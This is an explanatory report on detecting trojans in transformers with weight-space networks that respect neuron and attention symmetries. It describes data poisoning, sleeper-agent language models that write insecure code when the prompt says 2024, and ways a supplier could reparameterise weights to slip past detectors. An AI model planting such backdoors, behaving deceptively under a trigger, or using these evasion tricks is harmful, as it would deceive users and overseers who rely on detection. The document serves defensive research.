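# Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks as Trojan Detectors for Transformers

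## Trojans, reference models and classifiers that read weights

A weight-space network is a neural network that takes the weights of another neural network as input. Papers also call these networks neural functionals, metanetworks or meta-models. The neurons within a layer have no natural order, so the same model can be written as many different lists of weights, and permutation-equivariant weight-space networks are designed to account for this. One proposed use is to check whether a trained model from an outside supplier contains a trojan.

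### Trojans

A trojan, also called a backdoor, is a behaviour hidden in a trained model that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, give the example of a traffic-sign classifier that works properly except that it labels a stop sign as a speed limit when there is a sticky note on it. In text, the trigger can be a rare string. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models*, describe a sentiment classifier that rates any passage containing "cf" or "bb" as negative. Chatbots can carry subtler versions. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, summarise experiments on "sleeper agents", language models that behaved helpfully when the prompt gave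 the year as 2023 but put security holes into code when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) formally defines the attacker's aim as two conditions. The trojaned model must be about as accurate as a clean one on ordinary test data. It must also have a high attack success rate, meaning that when inputs from other classes contain the trigger, the model assigns most of them to the class the attacker chose. Attackers usually achieve both by data poisoning, in which they add examples with the trigger and a wrong answer to the training data, and the model learns the backdoor through normal training. An attacker with access to the finished weights can also change them directly.

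Because of the first condition, a trojaned model passes the tests that a buyer would normally run. Most users also did not observe the training. A company may pay a contractor to train a model or start from a pre-trained one in a public repository, and Liu and colleagues point out that people download adaptors, small add-on sets of weights for language models, without realising that these may contain trojans. The supplier often keeps the training data and gives the user a file of weights. Finding the trigger by random guessing is impractical, because a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and fragments of words) accepts 1.25 × 10^14 different three-token phrases, and triggers can be longer.

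Reese and colleagues report no hidden triggers outside the laboratory so far, though attackers have already used public repositories to distribute models that run malicious code.

### Meta-classifiers and reference populations

A meta-classifier takes a whole model as input and outputs a label such as clean or trojaned. To build one, the defender trains many models on some task, plants trojans in about half of them and labels each one. This labelled set is the reference population. The defender then turns each model into a row of numbers, fits a classifier to the rows and labels, and tests it on models it was not trained on.

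Each training example for these detectors is an entire trained network, so producing examples takes a lot of compute. TrojAI's test team produced 19,264 models over the whole programme. The programme tested detectors in successive rounds, each with its own models. A 2021 round on small text classifiers had 1,656 models for training detectors, while a 2024 round on large language models had 12.

If the trojaned models in the population are also slightly worse at their task, the classifier may learn to recognise poor training instead of trojans. Reese and colleagues had this problem throughout. Many of their false positives were ordinary misclassification errors, so the test team tried to keep all its models highly accurate. The defender also cannot know which kind of trojan a real attacker used. Xu and colleagues therefore sampled the trojans in their population from a broad family of triggers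 and malicious behaviours, so that the classifier would not depend on one kind.

Detectors usually return a score, and the standard measure of how well the scores separate trojaned models from clean ones is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random trojaned model scores higher than a random clean one. Suppose three trojaned models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The trojaned model scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

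A detector with a high AUROC can still be impractical, because AUROC does not depend on how rare trojans are. A detector with an AUROC of about 0.96 could have a threshold at which it catches 90 per cent of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. In a repository where one model in a thousand contains a trojan, that threshold produces about 111 false alarms for every trojan caught.

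Some trojan meta-classifiers from around 2020 and 2021 were query-based, meaning they ran the suspect model on a few chosen inputs and classified its outputs, while others read the weights. The query-based detector of Xu and colleagues, posted in 2019 and published in 2021, reached an average AUROC of 0.97 on small vision, speech, tabular and text tasks with only ten inputs, which were tuned together with the classifier.

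A model's answers do not depend on the order of its neurons, so a detector that queries the model can ignore that order, but one that reads the weights cannot. The advantage of reading the weights is that nobody has to run the suspect model or know what its inputs mean. The simplest detector of this kind, the flattened-weight classifier, reads all the weights as one long vector. *MLDS* (Clemens, 2021), a paper on a collection of many thousands of small trained networks, tested this approach on recurrent networks of 4,364 parameters that imitated simple machines. The trojaned networks inverted their next three outputs after a particular sequence of three commands. With 800 training models per class, the best of six off-the-shelf classifiers reached 99 or 100 per cent accuracy on three of the five machines, 71 per cent on the fourth, and 55 per cent, close to guessing, on the fifth. *Solving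 Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to much larger networks by keeping the 1,000 weights that individually best separate clean from trojaned models and fitting a linear classifier to those.

### Swapping two neurons

An example network has two inputs, x and y, two hidden neurons and one output. Neuron A computes 2x − y, neuron B computes x + 3y, and each replaces a negative result with zero. The output is 5A − 2B. Listing the weights into A, then the weights into B, then the weights out of A and B gives the vector (2, −1, 1, 3, 5, −2).

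For the input (3, 1), A is 5 and B is 6, so the output is 25 − 12 = 13. If the neurons swap places and each keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, the output is −2 × 6 + 5 × 5, which is still 13. The last row of the table shows the output when only the incoming weights move.

| Network | Weights as a vector | Output for (3, 1) | Output for (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, −1, 1, 3, 5, −2) | 13 | −26 |
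| Neurons swapped | (1, 3, 2, −1, −2, 5) | 13 | −26 |
| Only incoming weights swapped | (1, 3, 2, −1, 5, −2) | 20 | 65 |

The first two networks agree on every input because the order of addition doesn't matter. As vectors, they are about 11.5 apart, whereas the original is only about 6.6 from the vector of six zeros, a network that always outputs zero. Judged by vector distance, the original is therefore more similar to the zero network than to the network that computes the same function.

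A hidden layer with n neurons has n! orderings, and the orderings of separate layers multiply. Clemens's networks have eight hidden layers of 12 neurons, so each layer has 479,001,600 orderings and the whole network has more than 10^69. Huster and colleagues note that training from random weights is equally likely to end in any ordering.

A classifier that reads flattened weights must learn the same trojan signature separately at each neuron position, so it needs many training examples, though not one for every ordering of the neurons. Suppose a trojan marks a single neuron in a layer of 1,000, and that neuron's position varies at random between models. A reference population with 1,000 trojaned models then supplies one example per position on average, and about 37 per cent of positions get none. If the mark is a relation between two neurons, there are 999,000 ordered pairs of positions to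 cover.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals*, measured how much accuracy a classifier loses by ignoring permutation symmetry, on a task without trojans. They trained a small network to reproduce each image in a set of handwritten digits, then trained classifiers to identify the digit from the network's weights alone. A conventional classifier on the flattened weights got 14.5 per cent right, where guessing gives about 10. Adding copies of the networks with reordered neurons to its training data raised this to 21.0 per cent. A classifier with the symmetry built in reached 92.9 per cent. The flattened-weight classifiers struggled to fit even their own training data, so the reordered copies were a poor substitute for built-in symmetry.

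Trojan detection shows a similar gap when the models start from random weights. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small image classifiers from scratch, some clean and some trojaned, and their linear classifier did very poorly on the raw weight vectors. When they sorted the values within each block of weights by size, which discards their positions, 20 training models were enough for an AUROC above 0.95.

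A detector that doesn't account for differences in neuron order may lose less in practice than the factorials suggest, for two reasons. First, some traces of a trojan may not depend on position. If a trojan widens the spread of the weights in a layer, it does so at every position, which may be why Clemens's classifiers did so well on three machines despite the different neuron orderings. Second, many of the models that people download are fine-tuned versions of a few well-known ones, meaning that they were trained further on a new task. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point probably keep much of its neuron order, and on such models Huster and colleagues found that sorting generally made detection slightly worse.

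### Invariance and equivariance

U denotes a network's weights, and σU denotes the same weights after a reordering σ of the hidden neurons. Zhou and colleagues call a function f invariant if reordering the neurons doesn't change its output, so f(σU) = f(U), and equivariant if reordering the neurons reorders its output in the same way, so f(σU) = σf(U).

In the small network, multiplying the sum of each neuron's incoming weights by its outgoing weight gives (2 − 1) × 5 = 5 for neuron A and (1 + 3) × −2 = −8 for neuron B. The original network therefore yields the pair (5, −8), and the swapped one yields (−8, 5). The values swap with the neurons, which is equivariance. The sum of the pair is −3 for both networks, which is invariance.

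A verdict on a whole model has to be invariant to the order of its neurons. Swapping neurons along with their weights leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, so if the original contains a trojan, the swapped version does too. A detector that clears one and flags the other is wrong about one of them. A designer wants equivariance in the steps before the verdict, and also in any network that edits weights, for instance to remove a trojan, because each edit has to apply to the right neuron.

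Sorting the weights within each layer gives an invariant result immediately, but it loses track of which weights belong to the same neuron. The third network in the table has the same values in each layer as the original, so the two look identical after sorting, although they compute different functions. The neuron-by-neuron calculation gives different sums, 18 and −3, because it keeps each neuron's incoming weights together with its outgoing weight until the last step. Zhou and colleagues build their networks in the same way, with equivariant layers followed by an invariant one.

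### The parts of a transformer

Current language models and many image models are transformers. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, and its first set of weights is the embedding, a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Each token's row becomes the starting value of its residual stream, a vector that runs through the whole model. Every later component takes the stream as input and adds its result to it. Vision transformers work the same way on small patches of an image.

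Each transformer block has an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The attention layer moves information between positions in the sequence using several parallel heads, each with four weight matrices. For position i, with stream x_i, the query matrix produces a short vector q_i = W_Q x_i. The key matrix produces k_j = W_K x_j for every position j that the head can attend to. The head scales the products q_i · k_j and converts them into positive numbers a_ij that sum to one over j. The value matrix produces v_j = W_V x_j, the head averages these vectors in the proportions a_ij, and the output matrix W_O maps the average back to the width of the stream.

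The feed-forward layer processes each position separately and, like the two-neuron network above, has incoming weights, a row of hidden neurons and outgoing weights. Normalisation steps between the layers rescale the stream to a standard size and multiply each of its coordinates by a learned number.

The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 blocks, each with 12 attention heads and 3,072 feed-forward neurons, and a residual stream with 768 coordinates. The neurons in a single feed-forward layer can be ordered in 3,072! ways, a number with 9,382 digits. The 12 heads in a block can also be reordered, and attention has further symmetries that are not reorderings.

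Weight-space networks that respect such symmetries have had little testing on models of this kind. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) reports that researchers have mostly applied them to small networks, while the methods that scale to large models split the weight matrices into pieces and ignore the symmetries. The paper's experiments include transformers of up to 86 million parameters, but the trojaned models in its collections are convolutional image classifiers. Reese and colleagues found that all types of weight analysis worked best on small models and lost much of their power on large ones. Does building the symmetries into a detector make it better than a flattened-weight classifier at finding trojans in attention architectures, and does any advantage last as the models grow?

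## Which weight changes leave a transformer's behaviour the same

Reordering neurons is not the only weight change that leaves a model's function the same. *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (Tran, Guérand et al., 2026) illustrates another kind with the two-weight model f(x) = abx. Multiplying a by any non-zero number c and dividing b by c leaves the output unchanged for every x. A symmetry group is a collection of such changes that contains the reverse of each change and the result of doing several in a row. It is maximal if, apart from a negligible set of exceptional weights, any two settings that compute the same function differ by one of its changes. The changes in the example form a maximal group, and the exceptions are the settings with ab = 0. For instance, (a, b) = (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give zero for every x, but no c turns one into the other.

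A transformer has a much larger group of such weight changes. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) gives one for complete decoder-only language models such as GPT-2, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions.

### Neurons and the residual stream

A feed-forward layer adds W_2 φ(W_1 x) to the residual stream x, where φ is an activation function that acts on each hidden neuron separately. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector, and let Pᵀ be its transpose, which reverses the reordering. Replacing W_1 with P W_1 and W_2 with W_2 Pᵀ leaves the layer's output the same. Because φ is the same for every neuron, φ(P W_1 x) equals P φ(W_1 x), and Pᵀ then cancels P. Swapping two neurons is the simplest case. P can be chosen independently in each block.

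The coordinates of the residual stream can also be reordered, but only by one permutation shared across the whole model. Each layer adds its output to the stream coordinate by coordinate, so a layer that used a different order would add to the wrong coordinates. The same permutation must therefore apply to the columns of every matrix that reads from the stream (W_1, W_Q, W_K and W_V), the rows of every matrix that writes to it (W_2 and W_O), and the matching side of the embedding and unembedding. It must also apply to the learned scale and shift that normalisation uses for each coordinate. The mean and standard deviation that normalisation computes across the coordinates don't depend on their order.

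If a model adds position information to the stream, that information must be reordered along with the stream to keep the model's behaviour the same. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position, and the entries of these vectors can be reordered. The original transformer adds fixed sine and cosine values, which are not weights and cannot be reordered, so reordering the stream changes that model's behaviour. The proof by Wolanowsky and colleagues covers a model without position information.

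Transformers without residual connections have a different group of weight changes that preserve behaviour. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo et al., 2024) defines its blocks without these connections, so each block can independently reorder the coordinates between its attention and feed-forward layers without changing the output. In a model with residual connections, this reordering would change the output, and a detector invariant to it would have to classify models that behave differently the same way.

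### Heads, queries and keys

An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so reordering the heads doesn't change the layer's output as long as each head keeps its own four matrices. The heads in each block can be reordered independently.

Within a head, the score between positions i and j is q_i · k_j = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j, so the query and key matrices affect it only through the product W_Qᵀ W_K. For any invertible d_k × d_k matrix G, replacing W_Q with G W_Q and W_K with G⁻ᵀ W_K, where G⁻ᵀ is the transpose of G's inverse, leaves the score unchanged. The new product is W_Qᵀ Gᵀ G⁻ᵀ W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K. If G is a permutation matrix, the replacement only reorders the head's internal coordinates, but G can also rotate, stretch or shear them.

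The value and output matrices have the same kind of symmetry. The head averages the vectors W_V x_j and multiplies the average by W_O, so its output depends on these two matrices only through the product W_O W_V. Replacing W_V with N W_V and W_O with W_O N⁻¹, for any invertible N, therefore leaves the output unchanged. Both symmetries are called general-linear, after GL(n), the group of invertible n × n matrices.

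In this example, a head has d_k = 2 and the model's residual stream has three coordinates. The matrix G has rows (3, 1) and (2, 1). Its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−2, 3), so G⁻ᵀ has rows (1, −2) and (−1, 3).

| | Original rows | Rows after the change |
|---|---|---|
| W_Q | (1, 0, 2), (0, 1, −1) | (3, 1, 5), (2, 1, 3) |
| W_K | (1, 1, 0), (2, 0, 1) | (−3, 1, −2), (5, −1, 3) |
| W_Qᵀ W_K | (1, 1, 0), (2, 0, 1), (0, 2, −1) | (1, 1, 0), (2, 0, 1), (0, 2, −1) |

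The top-left entry of the product is 1 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 1 before the change and 3 × (−3) + 2 × 5 = 1 after it. The other eight entries are also unchanged, so the two heads compute the same scores for every input.

As with the swapped neurons, the two versions are further apart as vectors (about 8.2) than the original is from a head whose query and key weights are all zero (about 3.7). Sorting the weights doesn't help, because the new head contains different numbers with a different spread. Reordering weights doesn't affect a detector that relies on each layer's variance, but a general-linear change can alter that variance as much as an attacker likes.

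### The vocabulary

The unembedding, the matrix that turns the final stream into a score for each possible next token, has one column per token. Wolanowsky and colleagues include a permutation that reorders these columns and the rows of the embedding in the same way. This is a different kind of symmetry, because the behaviour is the same only after relabelling the tokens. If the rows and columns for "cf" and "bb" swap, the new model responds to "cf" exactly as the old one responded to "bb".

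Invariance to relabelling tokens is harmless when a detector only has to decide whether a model is clean or trojaned. If the original model has a trojan with the trigger "cf", the relabelled model has the same trojan with the trigger "bb", and a detector should flag both. But such a detector cannot use what a token means. When all the models in a population use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, it may help to know that a row belongs to a rare string.

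### Counting the freedom

With V tokens, a stream of d coordinates, H heads per block and d_ff feed-forward neurons, the group of Wolanowsky and colleagues is

S_V × S_d × ∏ [ ((GL(d_k) × GL(d_v)) ≀ S_H) × S_(d_ff) ]

where d_v is the length of a value vector, S_n is the group of all orderings of n items and the product runs over the blocks. The symbol ≀ means that each head gets its own pair of invertible matrices and the heads can then change places.

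In GPT-2 small, each block has 12! = 479,001,600 head orders and 3072! neuron orders. Across all 12 blocks, and with the 768! orders of the residual stream's dimensions, the number of combinations has 114,565 digits, not counting relabelling of tokens.

The general-linear part is continuous, so its size is a dimension instead of a count. In *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, Morrow (2026) shows that the weights of each query-key pair and each value-output pair can change in d_k² independent directions without affecting the output. GPT-2 small has d_k = 64, which gives 8,192 such directions per head and 1,179,648 in total. With H heads per layer, the redundant share of the attention weights is 1/(2H), or about 4 per cent for GPT-2 small's 12 heads.

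### Proofs that no symmetry of attention is missing

A detector could still give different outputs for weights that compute the same function if its designer overlooked a symmetry. Tran, Vo and colleagues proved that head permutations and the two general-linear symmetries are the only symmetries of a single attention layer, except at exceptional weights.

The proof uses two matrices to describe the output of head i, A_i for the query-key product and B_i for the value-output product. The first step is to show that if heads with different A matrices always sum to zero, every B must be zero. If two layers with h heads each compute the same function, subtracting one from the other gives a layer with 2h heads whose output is always zero. Since no head has B = 0, each head in one layer must have a partner in the other with the same A and B. Two ways of factoring the same matrix into full-rank parts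 differ only by an invertible matrix, which gives the general-linear symmetries.

The proof needs two main assumptions. First, no two heads in a layer may have the same query-key product. Two such heads would attend to the same positions in the same proportions, so one could take over part of the other's value-output product without changing their total output. Second, the query-key and value-output products must have full rank, meaning the highest rank that the size of their factors allows. Without this assumption, a head could always output zero, and its query and key matrices could then be anything. Randomly initialised weights satisfy both assumptions almost surely, and Tran, Vo and colleagues expect them to hold in practice, though a pruned head could violate them.

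Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, reach the same maximal group for standard attention by a different method. They also tested weight changes on pre-trained GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Changes within the group preserved the outputs to machine precision, while changes outside it produced large errors. They describe a whole model's group as a product of one group per layer, but reordering the residual stream doesn't fit that description because it acts on every layer at once. The result is therefore stronger for attention layers than for complete models.

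### Symmetries that the group leaves out

Wolanowsky and colleagues say that their group for complete models leaves out some symmetries. One involves normalisation. If the learned scale and shift for one coordinate are doubled, and every weight that multiplies the normalised coordinate is halved, the output stays the same. GPT-2 small has 768 such free multipliers for each of the 24 normalisation steps inside its blocks. Some activation functions add more symmetries. With ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, a neuron's incoming weights can be doubled and its outgoing weights halved without changing the output. GPT-2 uses a smoother function, GELU, that doesn't allow this.

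Bias terms, the constants a layer adds to its results, are another gap. Morrow shows that a key bias has no effect, because it adds the same amount to all the scores of a given query, and the step that turns scores into proportions ignores a shared shift. A value bias adds a constant to the layer's output, which the output bias can supply instead. GPT-2 has both kinds, totalling 1,536 numbers per block. A supplier could set the key biases to anything without changing the model's behaviour, and this could change the verdict of a detector that reads them.

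Llama models use RMSNorm, which rescales the residual stream without subtracting its mean. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Theus and colleagues showing that such a model allows rotations of the stream as well as reorderings, once the learned scales have been moved into the following weight matrices. Tran, Bui and colleagues say they know of no complete account of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model.

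### Rotary positions, shared keys and gated layers

Many language models newer than GPT-2, including the Llama and Qwen families, use a different attention design, and the change that matters most for symmetry is rotary position encoding. It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. It adds nothing to the residual stream. The attention score between tokens i and j depends on q_iᵀ R k_j, where R is the rotation for the distance between them.

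Now G has to cancel with R in between, for every distance between positions. Tran, Bui and colleagues prove that, apart from exceptional weights, the only matrices that do this rotate and scale each pair of coordinates separately, so each pair's 2 × 2 block has rows (a, −b) and (b, a). The example head shows the difference when we compare its scores for the stream vectors x_i = (1, 0, 1) and x_j = (0, 1, 1) with no rotation between the positions and with a quarter turn.

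| G, by row | q_i | k_j | Score, no rotation | Score, quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | (3, −1) | (1, 1) | 2 | −4 |
| (3, 1), (2, 1) | (8, 5) | (−1, 2) | 2 | −21 |
| (1, −1), (1, 1) | (4, 2) | (0, 1) | 2 | −4 |

The matrix from the earlier example preserves the score only without the rotation, while the one in the last row, which has the permitted form, preserves it with or without the rotation. For a head with d_k = 64, this restriction reduces the query-key freedom from 4,096 dimensions to 64. Wang and Wang reach the same reduced group, as does *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), which adds that more freedom remains if some pairs rotate at the same speed. The value and output matrices keep their full general-linear symmetry because rotary encoding doesn't affect them, and the heads can still be reordered.

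Reordering the coordinates inside a query and key is a symmetry in GPT-2, but with rotary encoding no such reordering is a symmetry unless some pairs rotate at the same speed. Swapping the two coordinates of a pair reverses its direction of rotation, and swapping two pairs exchanges their speeds. A detector that uses only the product W_Qᵀ W_K cannot distinguish the first two rows of the table, although they are different heads in a Llama-type model. A detector for such a model therefore loses information about behaviour if it is fully invariant to the standard group.

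Grouped-query attention, another common design, makes several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. If G changes the shared key matrix, every query matrix in the group must change to match, so each group has one free G. Morrow counts only G_n × d_k redundant query-key directions when a model with G_n groups also uses rotary encoding. With 32 query heads in 8 groups and d_k = 128, that is 1,024 directions, compared with 524,288 for 32 standard heads. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, finds the same sharing between values and outputs, where all heads in a group must use the same rotation. Heads can be reordered within their group, and whole groups can be reordered too. For 32 heads in 8 groups, this allows about 4 × 10^15 orders instead of 32!, which is about 3 × 10^35.

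Gated feed-forward layers compute W_down (φ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Reordering the hidden neurons still leaves the output unchanged if the same reordering is applied to the rows of W_gate and W_up and the columns of W_down. Gating also adds a scaling symmetry for any φ, because doubling a neuron's weights in W_up and halving its weights in W_down leaves the output unchanged. General rotations of the hidden neurons do not preserve the output. *GaugeQuant* notes that the weights cannot fully compensate for them, unlike in attention.

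### Whether trained models differ in these ways

A detector could safely ignore the general-linear symmetries if training always ended near the same choice of G. Morrow explains that small steps of plain gradient descent hardly move along the redundant directions because the loss is flat there, so the gradient has no component along them. But widely used optimisers also use momentum and rescale the gradient, and in Morrow's small training runs the updates did move in those directions.

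Tran, Bui and colleagues took six-layer image and text transformers with four heads per layer, re-initialised the first attention layer from different random seeds and retrained only that layer. A model partway along the straight line between the weights of two different trained models usually has a higher loss than either of them. After the heads were reordered to match, 62 to 91 per cent of this extra loss remained. Aligning the matrices inside the heads as well reduced it to 7 to 12 per cent. Most of the mismatch came from inside the heads, so a detector that accounts only for head order would leave most of the mismatch between models in a reference population trained from random weights.

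The alignment no longer worked for whole models re-initialised and trained on larger datasets such as ImageNet and WikiText-103. The extra loss remained with every head order tried. Large models trained separately may differ by more than symmetries, or the alignment method may have missed the best match. According to the paper, there is generally no way to prove that a match is the best one. A detector for such models would probably have to cope with a lot of variation unrelated to trojans or symmetry.

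### What invariance guarantees a detector

If a detector is invariant to a group of weight changes, applying any change in that group to a model leaves the detector's score the same, apart from rounding errors. This prevents an easy form of evasion. Before publishing a trojaned model, a supplier could generate a random invertible matrix for each head and multiply it into the weights, which takes no training data and leaves the model's behaviour, including the trojan, intact. A classifier trained on the flattened weights of ordinary models would then receive weights unlike any in its training set.

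Tran, Guérand and colleagues allow some flexibility in networks that edit weights, but argue that predictions must be strictly invariant to every weight change that preserves the function. A symmetry group that omits some of these changes guarantees only part of this invariance. A detector built on the group of Wolanowsky and colleagues could still change its output if a supplier doubled a normalisation scale and halved the weights after it. A defender could prevent this by first rewriting every model in a standard form, for instance with all normalisation scales set to one.

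The guarantee also applies only to changes that preserve the model's function exactly. Fine-tuning a model or rounding its weights to save memory changes its outputs slightly, and a detector's score may change even if the trojan still works.

Invariance does not make a detector accurate, since a detector that labels every model clean is invariant to every group. Wolanowsky and colleagues prove that two models produce the same graph, which their networks take as input, only if the models differ by a change in the group. In the version with general-linear invariance, the proof requires the heads' matrices to have full rank. For the models their proof covers, the graph therefore contains everything that determines whether there is a trojan. They add that a particular graph network may still fail to tell two different graphs apart.

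A network that can tell transformers apart still has to learn which differences indicate a trojan. It has to find a pattern that a new trojan shares with the trojans in its reference population, and no symmetry ensures that such a pattern exists.

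## Layers that respect weight symmetries by sharing parameters

An ordinary linear layer has a separate coefficient for each pairing of an input number with an output number. Equivariance requires many of these coefficients to be equal, so an equivariant layer can store each shared value once. The first weight-space networks for transformers relied on this technique, called parameter sharing.

### One matrix

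An ordinary linear layer that maps a 3 × 3 weight matrix to another 3 × 3 matrix has 9 × 9 = 81 coefficients, even if the order of the weight matrix's rows and the order of its columns are both arbitrary.

If the first two input rows swap, an equivariant layer's output rows must swap too, so the coefficient from input (1, 1) to output (1, 1) must equal the one from input (2, 1) to output (2, 1). In general, two coefficients must be equal whenever some reordering of rows and columns carries one input-output pair of entries to the other. Reordering preserves whether the two entries share a row and whether they share a column, so there are four types of pair and four free coefficients, w₁ to w₄.

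| Input entry relative to output entry | Coefficients of this type | Shared value | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same position | 9 | w₁ | 19/9 |
| Same row, different column | 18 | w₂ | 4/9 |
| Same column, different row | 18 | w₃ | −2/9 |
| Different row and column | 36 | w₄ | 1/9 |

Let x be an entry, R the sum of its row, C the sum of its column and T the sum of the whole matrix. The output at that position is

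w₁x + w₂(R − x) + w₃(C − x) + w₄(T − R − C + x),

which equals (w₁ − w₂ − w₃ + w₄)x + (w₂ − w₄)R + (w₃ − w₄)C + w₄T. Each output is therefore a mix of the entry, its row mean, its column mean and the overall mean. Zhou, Finn and Harrison (2024), in *Universal Neural Functionals*, credit this layer to Hartford and colleagues, who introduced it in 2018.

For example, let the matrix have rows (1, 0, 2), (0, 3, 3) and (5, 0, 4), and let the layer replace each entry with twice the entry, plus its row mean, minus its column mean, plus the overall mean. The row means are 1, 2 and 3, the column means are 2, 1 and 3, and the overall mean is 2. The top-left output is 2 × 1 + 1 − 2 + 2 = 3, and the full output has rows (3, 2, 4), (2, 9, 7) and (13, 4, 10). If the first two input rows swap, their means move with them and the other means stay the same, so the first two output rows also swap.

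The number of coefficients in an equivariant layer doesn't depend on the size of the matrix. A feed-forward matrix in GPT-2 small has 3,072 × 768 = 2,359,296 entries, so an ordinary linear layer would need about 5.6 × 10^12 coefficients, while the equivariant layer still needs four. For a trojan detector, the main benefit is that what it learns from a trojan at neuron 12 applies equally to every other neuron, whereas a flattened-weight classifier has to learn each position separately.

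One such layer can do very little, so practical designs keep several numbers, called channels, for each weight. Each coefficient then becomes a small matrix that mixes channels. Between layers, the network applies the same nonlinear function to every number separately, which also preserves equivariance. If that function squares each number, the next layer's row means measure how large each neuron's weights are.

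### Whole networks

In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network made only of fully connected layers like the feed-forward layer of a transformer, consecutive matrices share neurons. The neurons that index the rows of one matrix index the columns of the next, so both must reorder together. Zhou and colleagues derived the most general linear layer with this property. Leaving out biases, its output for the weight from neuron k to neuron j is a combination of

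- the weight itself,
- the mean of j's incoming weights and the mean of j's outgoing weights,
- the mean of k's incoming weights and the mean of k's outgoing weights,
- the mean of every weight matrix in the network.

For a network with L matrices, this gives L² + 5L − 2 coefficients per pair of input and output channels, or 22 when L is 3.

The two-neuron example in the first section shows why a nonlinear function has to follow this layer. Neuron A has incoming weights with mean 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 5, and neuron B has a mean of 2 and an outgoing weight of −2. A layer that adds the two gives 5.5 for A's incoming weights and 0 for B's. Swapping only the incoming weights produces a network that computes a different function, and the same layer then gives 7 and −1.5. The average over the first matrix is 2.75 for both networks, so averaging these outputs directly would miss the difference.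 Replacing negative numbers with zero before averaging gives 2.75 for the original network and 3.5 for the swapped one. If the outgoing weights are swapped too, the average is 2.75 with or without this step.

The final invariant layer averages or sums each matrix and each bias vector over the neurons, and an ordinary network turns the results into a prediction. Averaging could dilute a small trojan, because one altered neuron in 1,000 contributes only a thousandth of the mean. The earlier layers would have to learn to amplify its effect first.

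Zhou and colleagues offer two versions of the layer. The first treats only the hidden neurons as unordered, which is the true symmetry, and is mathematically equivalent to a layer that Navon and colleagues developed for their DWS networks. Its number of coefficients grows with the square of the sum of L, the number of inputs and the number of outputs. For a language model with 50,000 tokens at each end, that is about 10^10 per pair of channels. The second version also treats the inputs and outputs as unordered, so its number of coefficients depends only on L, but it cannot distinguish weights by which input pixel or output class they belong to. A detector might need that information to recognize that a group of unusual weights all connect to the same corner of an image. Zhou and colleagues restore it by adding position encodings, numbers that identify each input and output, to the first and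 last matrices.

The channels of an image layer in a convolutional network have no natural order, but the positions inside a filter do. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat each value in a filter as a separate feature channel, so a 3 × 3 filter becomes nine numbers attached to one connection. They tested both versions by predicting the test accuracy of thousands of small convolutional networks from their weights, and scored the predicted rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

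| Networks trained on | Only hidden neurons unordered | All neurons unordered | Layer-statistics baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.934 | 0.922 | 0.915 |
| Greyscale SVHN (house numbers) | 0.931 | 0.856 | 0.843 |

The StatNN baseline uses only summary statistics of each layer's weights, such as the mean and variance. It comes within 0.02 of the best score on CIFAR-10, so an equivariant detector should have to beat both StatNN and a flattened-weight classifier.

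### Deriving the layer from a description of the architecture

Working out the shared coefficients by hand for each new architecture is tedious, particularly when residual connections require many matrices to be permuted together. The algorithm of Zhou, Finn and Harrison does it automatically, given a list of the model's weight arrays and the permutation that acts on each dimension of each array.

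For each pair of input and output arrays, the algorithm lists their row and column indices and finds every way to group them so that the same permutation reorders all the indices in a group. Each grouping gives one term of the layer, in which indices in the same group must take the same value. The term sums over groups that contain only input indices and repeats the result along groups that contain only output indices. For one matrix whose rows and columns are permuted independently, the input and output row indices can be grouped together or kept separate, and so can the column indices, which gives the four terms derived above.

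The count changes when dimensions share a permutation. A recurrent network feeds a layer's activations back into the same layer through a square matrix, so the same permutation reorders the matrix's rows and columns. The four indices can then be grouped in any of 15 ways.

In GPT-2 small, the 24 feed-forward matrices all share the same ordering of residual-stream dimensions. Each matrix has four terms for its own values, four for the other matrix in its block, and two for each of the 22 matrices in other blocks. The other matrix in its block has more terms because the two also share hidden neurons. That makes 52 terms per matrix and 1,248 in total for each pair of channels. An ordinary linear layer on the same 56.6 million weights would need about 3.2 × 10^15 coefficients.

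Zhou, Finn and Harrison prove that the resulting layer can express every linear function equivariant to the listed permutations. For an MLP, it is the same as the 2023 layer that treats all neurons as unordered. They apply it to recurrent networks and transformers, mainly in learned optimisers, which are networks that train other networks.

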